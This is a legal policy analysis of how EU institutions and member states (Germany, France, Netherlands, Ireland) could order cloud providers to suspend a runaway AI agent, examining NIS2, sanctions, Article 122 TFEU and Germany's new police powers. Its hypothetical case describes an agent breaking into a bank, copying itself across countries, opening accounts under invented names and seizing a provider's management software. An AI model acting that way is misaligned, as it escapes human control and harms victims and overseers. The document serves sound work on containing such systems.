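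Under both routes, a committee of member states' representatives must still vote before the Commission can act. EU law has an urgent procedure that lets the Commission act first and consult the committee afterwards, but the proposal doesn't use it. The committee could perhaps vote within days, though the ban would normally still include a phase-out period for the components.

The authorities that enforce NIS2 would also enforce these bans, and Ireland's would again be responsible for the Dublin provider. They could order a company to "cease activities that infringe this Regulation", but only for breaches of the supply-chain rules. Before doing so, they would have to share their preliminary findings and give the company a reasonable time to reply. NIS2 allows an exception to that wait in urgent cases, but the proposal does not.

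In the Frankfurt case, the developer is the cloud provider's customer, not its supplier, so a ban on the provider's suppliers would not affect the agent. But the developer does supply the Spanish bank. If the Commission classed the agent as a component in the bank's key assets, a ban could force the bank to remove it. Like DORA, such a ban would deprive the developer of a customer without stopping the agent.

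The proposal has divided the member states. The Council's progress report of 22 May recorded their concerns about the supply-chain rules, according to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026). In July, governments wanted more say in decisions on high-risk suppliers and emergency measures, according to a document seen by Tar (*EU govts want revised cybersecurity supply-chain rules to give them more control*, 2026).

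By the end of November, they had reportedly dropped the plan to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks. Chinese equipment makers such as Huawei would still face restrictions in critical infrastructure, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). The Commission's ordinary list of high-risk suppliers depends on the country designations, so dropping them would require changes elsewhere in the text. At the start of December 2026, the act was still a proposal, so none of its powers was available.

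### Protecting services from foreign orders

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, is meant to prevent foreign governments from interrupting cloud services. It would create four assurance levels for cloud services sold to public bodies. The Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria.

From level 2, foreign-controlled providers would have to guarantee continuity and avoid foreign sanctions, except sanctions that were legitimate under EU or national law. Providers would also need a migration plan in case a foreign state restricted software they depended on. Such a plan could have helped European users when Anthropic's two models disappeared in June. Level 3 would exclude foreign-controlled providers unless the Commission had approved their home country. One condition for approval is that the country has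 no legal means of forcing a provider to disrupt its services.

Member states would have a year after the law took effect to decide which public activities needed level 2, 3 or 4, and up to 12 months to move any that were on an unsuitable cloud. A bank or an AI developer could still choose a service with no assurance level.

None of this would stop the Dublin provider from obeying a German, Irish or EU order. But if the agent ran on a level 2 service and the provider's American parent received a US order to shut it down, the safeguards might prevent the parent from doing so remotely. The provider's European staff would then have to decide for themselves whether to shut it down, or wait for an order from a European authority.

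### How sanctions bind a host

EU sanctions, officially "restrictive measures", are foreign-policy instruments. The Council first adopts a decision under the Treaty on European Union, normally by unanimity. It then adopts a regulation under Article 215 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which binds companies directly. The regulation requires only a qualified majority, on a joint proposal from the Commission and the EU's foreign-policy chief. The Council usually adopts both on the same day.

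Article 215 allows measures against countries, people, companies and "groups or non-State entities". The most common is an asset freeze. It requires anyone holding a listed person's property to freeze it, and bans everyone from making funds or "economic resources" available to that person, directly or indirectly. Economic resources are assets other than money that someone can use to obtain money, goods or services.

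The sanctions regulations don't mention servers in this definition, and a provider might argue that cloud computing is a service, not an asset. But a developer that rents servers and sells access to an agent running on them is using the servers to obtain money. A provider would be safest assuming that it has to stop renting them to a listed developer. In the Frankfurt case, listing the developer would therefore have much the same effect as ordering the provider to stop the developer's workload.

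Sanctions also avoid several problems that make the other laws hard to use. They apply throughout the EU from the day they take effect, so Germany wouldn't have to ask Ireland for help. They also don't require the provider to have broken any rule. A provider that in good faith refuses to deal with a listed person is generally protected from liability, which matters if it hesitates because it fears customers' claims. A 2024 directive requires member states to treat serious intentional violations as crimes. For the most serious ones, the maximum fine for a company must be at least 5% of its worldwide turnover or €40 million.

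However, the protection and the penalties depend on linking the servers to a named party. If the agent had rented other servers under a false identity, the provider would not know that the freeze covered them. The freeze might not apply if the agent no longer acted for the developer's benefit.

### Stark Industries

On 20 May 2025, the Council of the EU sanctioned Stark Industries, a web host registered in the United Kingdom, along with its chief executive, Iurie Neculiti, and its owner, Ivan Neculiti. According to the Council, they had enabled Russian state-sponsored groups to carry out cyberattacks and manipulate information in the EU and elsewhere. The Council acted under a sanctions framework it had created in October 2024 to respond to Russia's destabilising activities.

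Under the freeze, European data centers could no longer rent rack space or servers to Stark. They also couldn't accept its payments without permission from a national authority. They had to freeze any equipment Stark owned in their halls and could not simply return it. These duties applied even to data centers that had no part in the attacks.

The listing seems to have done little to stop the business. Recorded Future, a cybersecurity company, reported in August 2025 that Stark had rebranded as THE.Hosting under a Dutch company, WorkTitans B.V., and moved its Russian infrastructure to another firm. The journalist Brian Krebs similarly concluded in September that Stark had changed names and transferred assets to related companies. The press had reported the planned sanctions nearly two weeks before the Council acted.

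In principle, the freeze also covers companies that a listed person owns or controls. But an authority has to prove the connection, and a data center is not liable if it had no reasonable cause to suspect one. Stark's managers needed new companies and contracts to stay in business. An AI agent that could open cloud accounts under invented names might get around a freeze within minutes.

On the day it listed Stark, the Council also gave itself the power to ban dealings involving physical assets, such as ships, aircraft and parts of digital networks, that are linked to Russia's destabilising activities. Sanctions could therefore apply to a particular piece of equipment as well as to its owner. If Russian intelligence were running an agent from identifiable servers, the Council might be able to list those servers, and they would stay listed even if their owner changed its name.

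### The ban on carrying RT and Sputnik

The Council can also order intermediaries to stop carrying a company's output. On 1 March 2022, five days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, it banned the broadcasting of Sputnik and several channels of the Russian state network RT. The ban applied to anyone who might "enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute to" the broadcasts, including satellite operators, internet providers and video platforms, even if they had done nothing wrong.

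The Council could forbid all companies in the EU to supply computing to a named organisation. It did something similar in October 2025, when it barred EU companies from supplying certain AI and high-performance computing services to the Russian government. That ban is probably the best precedent for a sanction that binds compute providers directly.

RT France asked the EU's General Court to annul the broadcasting ban, and lost on 27 July 2022 (T-125/22). It argued that only national media regulators could ban a broadcaster. The Court held that the Council has broad discretion in foreign policy and that a temporary broadcasting ban was within its powers. National regulators could not have achieved the same result, because their decisions apply only in their own territory.

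RT France also complained that the Council had not heard it before imposing the ban. The Court accepted the lack of a hearing because there was a war on the EU's borders and the ban had to take effect quickly to work. If a compute provider had to drop a customer overnight and made the same complaint, it would probably lose too, provided the danger were equally clear.

The most difficult issue was freedom of expression. The Court found the restriction justified because it was temporary and reversible, had a clear legal basis and protected public order and security from a propaganda campaign in support of the war. RT France could still do research and interviews. It found that milder measures, such as warning labels or a ban on particular content, would have been less effective or impossible to apply to a 24-hour channel.

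Suspending an agent would usually restrict much less speech than closing a news channel, so the Council would have an easier case in that respect. But the Court relied heavily on the war in Ukraine and on the Russian state's control over RT. The judgment therefore gives little support for sanctions against a developer that no foreign government controls and that wants its agent stopped.

### Could the Council sanction anyone over an accident?

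If nobody intended the attack on the Spanish bank, the sanctions used against Stark would not apply, because they require a link to the Russian government's actions or policies.

The EU's cyber sanctions, created in 2019, are more promising because they don't require a hostile state. They cover attacks that have a significant effect and pose an external threat to the EU or its member states. An attack can qualify as external because the people behind it are based outside the EU, as the American developer might be. The Council can list those responsible and anyone who facilitated an attack, "whether by action or omission". That might include a developer that knew its agent was breaking into banks and chose to leave it running.

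A developer that tried to stop its agent and failed would be much harder to list. The recitals of the 2019 decision recommend focusing on attacks carried out "wilfully", because the purpose is deterrence. The agent might be breaking in deliberately in some sense, but it is not a person or company that the Council can name. The Court of Justice's judgment in Kadi II (2013) also requires the Council to have a sufficiently solid factual basis for each listing, which it might lack while investigators were still working out what had gone wrong.

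The Council could create new sanctions for AI systems that escape control, since the treaties give it wide discretion to pursue the EU's security through foreign policy. However, all 27 governments would have to agree on the wording, probably while Washington objected to sanctions on an American company. They can act within days, as they did when they banned RT after Russia invaded Ukraine. But they first sanctioned anyone for cyberattacks in July 2020, more than three years after WannaCry, one of the attacks concerned.

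An asset freeze could also hinder the developer's own response to the agent. The developer might need to pay European security firms to trace the agent and the Dublin provider to preserve evidence. After a listing, many of these dealings would require an official's permission. A ban only on supplying computing for the agent would be safer, but the Council would have to write one specially.

Sanctions would suit the Frankfurt case much better if a criminal group outside the EU had stolen the model and was using the agent to rob banks. The Council could then name a hostile actor, and the freeze would obstruct that group instead of a developer trying to help. If the developer were a Paris company and the whole accident took place inside the EU, the threat would not be external, so foreign-policy sanctions would be the wrong instrument. The Council would need a different legal basis, perhaps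 the EU's economic-emergency clause in Article 122.

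## Who is in charge in an emergency, the EU or the member states?

Nobody is in charge of the whole response. Each member state can use its own powers on its own territory, within the limits of EU law. The EU can act only where its treaties give it the power to do so, and they give it no general power to declare an emergency and issue orders.

The closest thing the EU has to a direct power to order a suspension is Article 122(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), the economic-emergency clause. It lets the Council act by majority vote, without the European Parliament. If a runaway AI system were seriously damaging the economies of several states, the Council could plausibly use the clause to order compute providers across the EU to suspend it. Adopting the order would probably take days, and national officials would have to enforce it. The EU's cyber-crisis bodies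 could start work much sooner, but none can instruct an operator.

### What the treaties leave to the states

Under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union (TEU), the EU has only the powers that the member states have given it, and all others stay with the states. National law often lets a government declare an emergency and gain temporary extra powers. Moberg cites a survey of emergency law in which 18 of 21 countries reported a general framework of this kind.

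The treaties have no such clause, and the word "emergency" appears in only two of their articles. One of them, Article 78(3) TFEU, concerns a sudden arrival of migrants. The Council used it in 2015 to relocate 40,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece, but the article would be useless against an AI agent. Moberg suggests that governments may not regard the treaties as equal to their own constitutions and may still see emergencies as a national matter.

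If an agent disrupted hospitals in five countries, the Commission could give orders only under a treaty article or an existing law that covered the problem. Otherwise, it could only offer help and advice.

### The limits of the national-security reservation

Article 4(2) TEU requires the EU to respect essential state functions, such as maintaining law and order, and provides that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Germany might conclude that it could disregard EU law altogether by calling the agent a threat to national security.

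The Court of Justice held on 6 October 2020, in La Quadrature du Net (C-511/18 and two joined cases), that each state defines its own essential security interests, but that acting for national security does not by itself release a state from EU law. The cases concerned French and Belgian laws that made companies keep data on their customers' communications, such as who had contacted whom, when and from where. The Court rejected several governments' argument that EU law did not apply because the data served national security.

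Under the Court's reasoning, the EU's directive on electronic privacy does not apply when a state's own services intercept communications without imposing duties on a company, but it does apply when the state makes a company process the data.

An order to the Dublin provider would impose a duty on a company, so a court would probably apply EU law to the order, including the E-Commerce Directive and the Charter. Germany would have a better argument for applying only national law if its intelligence service disabled the agent with its own tools. But the Court was interpreting one directive, and the distinction may not apply as clearly to laws with a broader national-security exclusion, such as IMERA.

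A state can still do more to protect national security than to pursue any other aim. The Court said national security covers the prevention of activities that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures, such as terrorism. A state could order companies to keep everyone's data for a limited period if it faced a serious threat that was genuine and present or foreseeable, subject to review by a court or an independent body. An agent that was shutting down hospitals and power stations across Germany would probably be a serious enough threat, whereas a break-in at one bank would normally be a matter for the police.

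Governments and courts still disagree about where the limit lies. Belgium lost two data-retention laws after judgments of the Court in 2014 and 2020, and its third, from 2022, is now under challenge, according to Berthélémy and Lund (2026) in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention*. The two digital-rights campaigners think the Advocate General's opinion of 3 September 2026 gives governments too much freedom.

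A state that relies on secret intelligence may also have to disclose the gist of it. The Court held in ZZ (C-300/11, 2013) that a person who challenges an immigration decision made on security grounds must learn at least the essence of those grounds. Matevžič (2026) writes in *Bukla (C-26/25)* that in Hungary the security agencies' opinion binds the immigration authority, but neither the authority nor the foreigner learns the reasons for it. The authority therefore cannot assess for itself whether the decision is necessary and proportionate.

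These cases concern individuals, but the Charter's right to an effective remedy also protects companies. A German order that gave the Dublin provider no reason except "national security" would be vulnerable in court.

### Why internal-market law yields rules more easily than orders

NIS2, the DSA and IMERA all rest wholly or partly on Article 114 TFEU, which lets Parliament and the Council align national laws to help the internal market function. The article best suits general rules. For example, a common security standard for cloud services removes the obstacle to trade created by 27 different national standards, but an order to switch off one customer's servers does not align national laws.

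The Court can annul an internal-market law if its link to the market is too weak. It did so in 2000 with an EU ban on tobacco advertising (C-376/98), partly because forbidding advertisements on parasols and ashtrays did nothing to help trade. A law that let the Commission shut down dangerous AI systems would also need a link to the market. Lawmakers could argue that conflicting national shutdown rules make it harder to offer cloud services across borders. Their argument would be weaker if the law were mainly about national security.

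Article 114 does not rule out individual orders, though. In 1994 the Court upheld a product-safety law under which the Commission could require states to act against a specific dangerous product (C-359/92). In 2014 it went further and upheld the power of ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, to ban certain trades directly in an emergency (C-270/12). ESMA can do so if there is a cross-border threat to markets or financial stability and the national authorities have not dealt with it adequately.

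The ESMA power would be a good model for the Frankfurt case. An EU body with an equivalent power over compute providers could instruct the Dublin company if Ireland failed to act. But EU lawmakers would have to create that power before the emergency, and IMERA took about two years from proposal to adoption.

Article 114(10) lets member states act first in emergencies under harmonised rules. Where appropriate, a harmonising law must include a safeguard clause that allows them to take provisional measures for non-economic reasons, such as public security, under EU supervision. The AI Act's procedure for dangerous systems follows this pattern.

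### Could the Council improvise under Article 122?

The Council can act under Article 122(1) TFEU without an earlier law authorising it to do so. On a proposal from the Commission, it may decide "in a spirit of solidarity between Member States" on measures "appropriate to the economic situation". The article gives severe difficulties in the supply of certain products, notably energy, as an example of when the Council may act.

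Mańko (2025), in *Legal bases in Article 122 TFEU*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, traces the clause to the 1957 Treaty of Rome. The original version required unanimity, but a qualified majority is now enough, as it is for the Chips Act's crisis stage. No single state, including Ireland, could therefore veto a measure.

Parliament has no vote on Article 122 measures. Since July 2024, its own rules have provided for it to ask the Commission President to explain the choice of Article 122. Its legal affairs committee then checks that choice, and Parliament can ask the Court to annul the measure. A lawsuit takes far too long to prevent an emergency order from taking effect, unless the Court suspends the order in the meantime.

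As Mańko explains, a measure under Article 122(1) also has the same legal rank as ordinary EU legislation, so a conflict with an existing law does not by itself make it invalid. The Dublin provider therefore could not defeat a Council stop order merely by pointing out that NIS2 makes Ireland its only supervisor.

In 2022, the Council adopted five regulations under Article 122 to deal with the energy crisis. One required member states to cut electricity use at peak hours by 5% and to impose a temporary levy on the surplus profits of oil, gas, coal and refinery companies. Another set up joint gas purchasing. A third would have barred exchanges from accepting certain gas trades above a price limit, but prices never rose high enough to trigger the limit.

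The levy is before the Court of Justice. On 22 October 2026 an Advocate General, who advises the judges, concluded that Article 122(1) was a valid basis for it and described it as an urgent, temporary and proportionate economic measure (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Rantos*, 2026). His opinion doesn't bind the Court, which has yet to give judgment.

The use of Article 122(1) that comes closest to a stop order dates from 12 December 2025, when the Council of the European Union adopted *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025), which forbids transfers of the Russian central bank's frozen assets. The EU had frozen them through sanctions that the 27 governments had to renew unanimously every six months. A single veto could have forced the EU to return the money, as Mayer Brown (2025) explains. Under Article 122(1), a majority could keep the assets frozen indefinitely.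 The regulation binds the financial companies that hold the assets and requires them to stop transfers.

### The argument for an EU-wide stop order

Suppose the agent has copied itself from Frankfurt to servers in Ireland, the Netherlands and Poland. Ports and haulage firms are at a standstill. The Commission proposes a regulation that orders every compute provider in the EU to suspend the agent's known accounts and virtual machines for 14 days. The case for using Article 122(1) rests on five premises:

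1. The agent has created an economic situation serious enough for the Council to act.
2. Suspending the agent is an economic measure.
3. The Council can bind private companies as well as governments.
4. No other procedure is the proper one.
5. The Council can act in time, and somebody can enforce its decision.

Article 122(1) doesn't explicitly require a crisis, and the Court has recognised that the Council had wide discretion under an earlier version of the clause. One commentator whom Mańko quotes thinks it is enough that the economic situation "risks becoming" problematic, which could allow action before the damage is complete. But the Council's Legal Service thinks the article does require an emergency, and treats its example of severe supply difficulties as a guide to how serious the situation must be. A standstill at ports in four countries would probably meet that standard, but disruption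 at one Spanish bank would not. An agent that frightened experts but had not yet harmed anyone would be a difficult case, because the Commission would have to predict the economic damage.

The provider's best objection is that stopping a dangerous machine is a security measure rather than an economic one. The Council's Legal Service has written that measures under this clause must be economic in nature. The head of the Commission's Legal Service, writing in a private capacity, would also include non-economic measures that "produce significant economic consequences". Getting the ports working again would be such a consequence.

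The Russian asset freeze supports the broad view, because the Council treated an act with obvious foreign-policy aims as a response to "serious economic difficulties". But the precedent is vulnerable. *From Security to Economics* (2025), an article on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, argues that the freeze still primarily serves foreign policy and therefore exceeds the powers the states conferred on the EU. The Advocate General's opinion on the energy levy supports the broad view less, because a levy that redistributes profits is much more clearly economic than an order to suspend software.

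**Binding companies.** Article 122(1) does not specify who must carry out the Council's measures, but the Council has already addressed companies directly, in the asset freeze and the limit on gas trades. A possible objection is that the clause refers to solidarity between states, and that most of the 2022 measures either worked through governments or left companies a choice. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/2576* (2022), on joint gas purchasing, gives the voluntary nature of most of its measures as one reason it is proportionate.

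That objection mainly affects how much evidence the Council needs. A compulsory order restricts the freedom to conduct a business, so the Council would have to show that it was necessary and proportionate. This is another reason to limit the order to named accounts. A broad instruction to "suspend the agent wherever it runs" might be impossible to obey, because providers normally can't see what their customers' machines are computing.

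Article 122(1) applies "without prejudice to any other procedures" in the treaties. The Council's Legal Service concludes that the Council therefore may not use it to bypass the normal legislative process. This is a minor obstacle in an emergency, because no ordinary law can pass in time. The provider might also argue that the Council should have used sanctions, but sanctions are poorly suited to an accident.

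The principle of subsidiarity in Article 5 TEU is a more serious problem. Outside its exclusive powers, the EU may act only if the member states can't achieve the aim well enough themselves. In the original Frankfurt case, where the agent runs in one hall, a single national order would be enough. The Council has a stronger case if the agent is moving between countries faster than governments can coordinate, or if one government refuses to act while servers in its territory are attacking other countries. An outvoted government could still invoke Article 4(2) and argue that the Council was taking over its national security. The Council would answer that it was protecting the EU economy and leaving enforcement to the states.

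A pending case will show how freely the Council can choose Article 122 over the ordinary procedure. In 2025 the Council used it to create SAFE, a €150 billion programme of defence loans. Parliament sued (Case C-560/25; Council of the European Union, *Case before the Court of justice of the European Union*, 2025), arguing that the conditions of Article 122 were not met and that the Council should have used Article 173 on industrial policy, which gives Parliament a vote. Parliament asked the Court to keep SAFE in effect in the meantime, according to the European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE) through the reinforcement of European defence industry*. Chieze, in *The European Parliament’s Challenge to SAFE*, expects the Council to win. Even if the Council loses, the ruling might not much affect its ability to order a suspension of services overnight, since a lending programme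 can more easily wait for Parliament's vote than such an order can.

The asset freeze shows how quickly the procedure can work. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on emergency measures* (2025) is dated 3 December 2025, and the Council adopted the regulation nine days later. National ambassadors approved an updated version by a "very clear majority" and sent it for a written vote, which does not require ministers to meet, according to NV's *EU tightens grip on frozen Russian assets, bypassing Hungary* (2025).

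A written vote on an AI emergency could be even faster if governments agreed on the danger. But governments had been discussing the Russian assets for years and knew who held them. The Commission would first have to find out where an AI agent was running, and the list of accounts could be out of date before the vote ended.

The regulation would bind providers as soon as it took effect. If a provider refused to comply, national officials would have to enforce it. Under Article 299 TFEU, Council decisions are directly enforceable against companies only when the decisions require payment. Europol, the EU's police agency, cannot take coercive measures because Article 88 reserves them for national authorities.

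Together, the premises support a short, specific order against an agent that is already causing economic damage in several states. They give little support for closing data centers as a precaution. The short order would come after national authorities had spent the first days trying to contain the agent, and would help keep it off servers across the EU.

The Council could save time by preparing a framework now and activating it when needed. It has used Article 122(1) for two such standing instruments, on emergency support in 2016 and on medical supplies in 2022. A study for Parliament that Mańko discusses cites them as evidence that measures under Article 122(1) need not be temporary. Other scholars accept standing frameworks only if each activation has a time limit. But if the Council has time to prepare a framework, it also has time to pass an ordinary law under Article 114, with Parliament's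 consent.

### The solidarity clause

Article 222 TFEU requires the EU and its member states to act jointly if a member state suffers a terrorist attack or a natural or man-made disaster. A runaway agent that disabled a country's hospitals could count as a man-made disaster, whether or not anyone intended it.

However, the clause provides for help, which the affected state has to request. Under the Council's 2014 rules, it should do so only if the crisis clearly overwhelms its own capabilities. The EU then mobilises "all the instruments at its disposal". That phrase covers existing instruments and does not create a power to command companies. If Spain invoked the clause because of the attacks from Frankfurt, Germany would have to assist but could choose how, so Spain could not use the clause to make Germany cut the power to the hall.

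No state appears to have invoked Article 222. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France instead invoked the mutual-defence clause in Article 42(7) TEU, which let it ask other governments for help directly.

### Who coordinates a large cyber incident?

Several EU bodies and arrangements would become involved before the Council voted on anything. They share information, offer expertise and prepare political decisions.

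| Body or arrangement | What it does | Can it give an operator an order? |
|---|---|---|
| National response teams (CSIRTs) | Receive incident reports, issue warnings and help victims | Not under NIS2, though national law may place a team inside an authority that can |
| EU-CyCLONe | Brings together the national authorities that manage cyber crises | No |
| ENISA | Supports both networks and runs the cybersecurity reserve | No |
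| Cyber Blueprint (2025) | Describes who should do what in a cyber crisis | No, it is a non-binding recommendation |
| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | Provides private incident-response experts on request | No |
| Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR) | Coordinates governments and EU institutions at political level | No |

The response teams handle the technical work. In the Frankfurt case, the Spanish team could send the attacking addresses to its German and Irish counterparts within minutes through the EU-wide CSIRTs network. The German team belongs to the BSI, which is also Germany's NIS2 authority. The BSI could therefore act on a warning to its team by issuing a binding instruction, but only to a company under German supervision.

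EU-CyCLONe works one level higher. NIS2 tasks it with building a shared picture of a large-scale incident, assessing the consequences and proposing ways to reduce them. An incident is large-scale if it exceeds one state's capacity to respond or has a significant impact on at least two states. The version of the case with paralysed ports would probably qualify. The Commission is a member if a large-scale incident seriously affects sectors that NIS2 covers, or is likely to, and otherwise an observer. If the network agreed that the agent's servers should go offline, each authority would still need a power under its own country's law to make that happen.

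The Cyber Blueprint, which the Council adopted in June 2025, links this technical and operational work to political decisions. It is a recommendation, so governments are not legally required to follow it. Its practical value would come from exercises held before an emergency, which could help German and Irish officials in the same way as the proposed joint examination teams.

The EU Cybersecurity Reserve, created by the Cyber Solidarity Act, is the only one of these arrangements that sends people to work on affected systems. Through it, a member state can request help from security companies under contract to the EU. These companies could remove the agent from a Polish port's network if the port agreed, but the reserve gives them no right to enter the Dublin provider's systems without the provider's consent.

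The Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR) brings together the Council presidency, the affected states and the EU institutions. The presidency can activate it for information-sharing alone or for full political coordination, and a request under the solidarity clause activates it automatically. Their discussions could produce a common position or prompt the Commission to propose a measure under Article 122. The provider would have no new legal duty until the Council adopted that measure.

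### Does the EU need an emergency constitution?

Kukavica (2026), in *The Constitutional Contours of EU Crisis Law*, describes scholars' proposals for an "emergency constitution", a self-contained set of treaty rules that would settle in advance how authority passes between institutions in an emergency. He contrasts this with current law, which he calls a "patchy quilt". It mixes EU emergency powers, exceptions for member states, agreements that governments make outside EU law, and crisis laws such as IMERA.

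One argument for a single set of rules is speed. In an AI emergency, EU lawyers might spend the first night debating whether a stop order is economic enough to fall under Article 122. A clear clause would settle that question in advance, so officials could start locating the servers sooner.

The EU already improvises in emergencies, which favours the executive because the Commission proposes measures and national ministers decide on them. A second article on Verfassungsblog (2025) describes a growing reliance on emergency powers without Parliament, which began in the pandemic and increased in the energy crisis. An emergency constitution could require parliamentary approval, time limits and judicial review for every emergency measure, instead of leaving these safeguards to whoever drafts each one.

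Opponents can point out that the existing patchwork has worked. After the Conference on the Future of Europe, a public consultation that ended in 2022, thirteen member states argued that the handling of COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine showed how much the EU could do under its current treaties. The Council used a clause about economic difficulties to gain time for Ukraine, which suggests that a determined majority can usually find a legal basis. The counterargument is that a court might later reject that basis, and a company facing an order needs to know immediately whether the order is valid.

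A standing power could also make emergencies routine. An EU-wide shutdown power created for runaway AI could be used for other purposes, such as suspending a messaging service during riots. Moberg reports a related concern from another EU lawyer, Guido Bellenghi, that blurring crisis and emergency opens the way to a permanent state of emergency. These concerns support a strict definition of an emergency at least as much as they support having no emergency clause, since the vague wording of Article 122 already makes it easy to expand its use.

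Political responsibility is harder to assign. If a shutdown in Frankfurt cuts off a German hospital, German voters can punish the government that ordered it. They can do much less to punish a majority of the EU's 27 governments. But Spanish voters can't punish the German government if it leaves the agent running and they suffer the damage. The case for an EU power is therefore much stronger for an agent that crosses borders than for one that a single state can contain.

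Treaty change looks unlikely. In November 2023 Parliament proposed replacing Article 122 with a new emergency clause in Article 222, under full parliamentary scrutiny. The proposal passed by 291 votes to 274, with fewer than half of all members in favour. The Council did not act on it, and Kukavica sees no prospect of reform while most governments oppose reopening the treaties.

An ordinary law is more realistic, because it needs only a majority in Parliament and a qualified majority of governments. Lawmakers could use Article 114 to give an EU body an emergency power over compute providers, as they gave ESMA one over financial trades. The power could be limited to cases where an agent is causing cross-border harm and the responsible state has failed to act, and each order could expire after a few days. Such a law would not settle the wider question of an emergency constitution, but it would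 let an EU body instruct the Dublin provider even if Ireland had not yet passed its NIS2 law.

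## What can member states order under their own powers?

Some national authorities can order server operators to stop the same night. Germany has gone furthest. In November 2026, its parliament approved a law allowing federal police to prohibit the operation of a computer system that endangers others, without a judge's approval. In France, the prime minister can interrupt an online service in exceptional circumstances even if no statute provides for it. Dutch emergency economic law mainly aims to keep goods available, so it helps little here. Ireland, where many large cloud providers have their European base, would have to rely on its courts.

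| Power | Who signs | Workload | Service | Facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: ban on operating an IT system | Federal police, without a judge | Yes | Only if the danger comes from the whole service | Very unlikely |
| Germany: general police law | Police of the federal state, here Hesse | Yes | In extreme cases | As a last resort |
| France: exceptional circumstances | The prime minister | Probably | Yes, temporarily | Untested |
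| France: domain blocking | The cybersecurity agency | No | Can make a website unreachable | No |
| Netherlands: Goods Availability Act | Any minister | No | No | No |
| Netherlands: order to make data inaccessible | A prosecutor, with a judge's authorisation | Probably | Unlikely | No |
| Ireland: injunction | A High Court judge | Yes | Unlikely | Very unlikely |

### Germany's ban on operating a computer system

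Germany's new law lets the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) prohibit the operation of an IT system to avert a danger it poses. The Bundestag approved the law in mid-November, according to *Germany reinforces cyber-attack defence* (2026). The Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, approved it on 20 November, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu* (2026). The law takes effect the day after its official publication. The details below come from the government's bill of 22 June, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), and parliament may have changed some of them before the vote.

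The ban in section 68b of the BKA's governing law covers the agent's servers and presumably its virtual machines too. It would cover a cloud region only if the danger came from the region as a whole. The section is a poor basis for closing a data hall, because a data hall is a building with power and cooling.

The danger must be that a computer crime, such as unauthorised access, computer fraud or sabotage, will affect someone's data or systems. The power wouldn't cover an agent that only spread false rumours, and neither would the powers under NIS2. The danger must also be concrete, so losing control of an agent isn't enough by itself, but the police can act before the first break-in.

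According to the bill's explanatory notes, the objective elements of the offence are sufficient, meaning the act itself, whether or not anyone intended the crime. The aim is to avert a danger rather than to punish anyone, so a provider would have a weak objection if it argued that these offences apply to "whoever" breaks in and that a program is not a person.

The BKA's jurisdiction is a bigger obstacle, since general policing in Germany belongs to the 16 federal states. The BKA could use the ban for its existing protective tasks, such as preventing international terrorism and guarding senior politicians, but these don't fit the Frankfurt case. The bill also gives it a new task of averting cyberattacks, which applies in three situations:

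- The danger is serious and Germany can avert it only together with foreign or international authorities.
- It threatens the functioning of federal authorities or institutions.
- It could affect Germany's defence or its standing among other countries.

An attack on a federal ministry would clearly qualify, but the break-in at the Spanish bank might not. It would have to be serious, for instance because the bank is indispensable to the public or because the attack endangers many people's systems. German police would also have to be unable to stop it without foreign help. If the Hesse state police could end the attack by disconnecting some servers in Frankfurt, the BKA might have no jurisdiction.

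The Federal Police, which guard borders and railways, would get the same power for their own tasks. They could use it if the agent were attacking train control systems.

### Who receives the ban, and what if they ignore it

A ban would most likely be addressed to a hosting company. The notes on the Federal Police power list telecoms companies and digital service providers as the typical recipients. The German government expects the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) to issue about 300 bans a year, each requiring about 100 hours of work from the companies involved. These figures suggest that bans would be used routinely against infected servers and the machines that control them. The notes don't discuss runaway AI, but nothing in the wording excludes it.

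The bill requires a judge's order only if the police break into a private IT system without consent in a way that lets them collect data. Even then, a BKA department head can give the order in an emergency, but the order lapses unless a court confirms it within three days. The bill doesn't specify the rank of the official who signs a ban under section 68b.

Ignoring a ban could cost a company up to €500,000, which is trivial for a large cloud provider. But the BKA can also act without the company's cooperation by seizing servers, blocking the agent's traffic, or entering the attacking system and deleting the software behind the attack. According to the notes, police may need to enter a system themselves if hackers have taken over the provider and nobody there can respond. This power would also cover an agent that had taken over the provider's management software, which is one of the hardest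 versions of the Frankfurt case.

The BKA can also forbid the provider to tell the people affected. This might be useful if the agent could read its developer's email.

According to the notes, the police often can't switch a system off immediately, or can't predict what would happen if they did. Attackers may notice the police and move to other servers.

Bitkom (2026), Germany's digital industry association, accepts that the state needs more capacity to act, but warns of deep intrusions into IT systems and heavy burdens on companies that have done nothing wrong. In July, it had asked for clear limits on, and court review of, related powers over the internet's domain system.

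### The German cybersecurity office

In the Frankfurt case, the BSI can give NIS2 instructions only to the operator of the hall. Separately, it can order telecoms companies to redirect or block harmful traffic. In 2025, the BSI told parliament that this power was too narrow because it covered only companies with more than 100,000 customers. The new law extends the power to cloud and data-center providers. The BSI could order them to redirect or block traffic to a named domain or address, if this is technically possible for them and the cost is reasonable.

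That would cut some of the agent's connections but leave it running. The Spanish bank might not benefit, because the power mainly protects German government networks and the companies that German cybersecurity law classes as essential or important.

### General police law

Police in Hesse don't need a special cyber power, because section 11 of the state's Public Security and Order Act allows them and the public-order authorities to take the measures necessary to avert a danger to public security in an individual case. "Public security" includes the legal order and people's rights and property, so the section could cover an agent that manipulates share prices without breaking into any computer system. Neither NIS2 nor the new federal ban would cover such an agent.

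The police must first turn to whoever is responsible for the danger. German law recognises two kinds of responsibility, one for a person's conduct and one for the condition of a thing. The developer is responsible for its conduct because it launched the agent. The Dublin provider has done nothing wrong, but it is probably responsible for the condition of the servers the danger comes from, because it owns and controls them.

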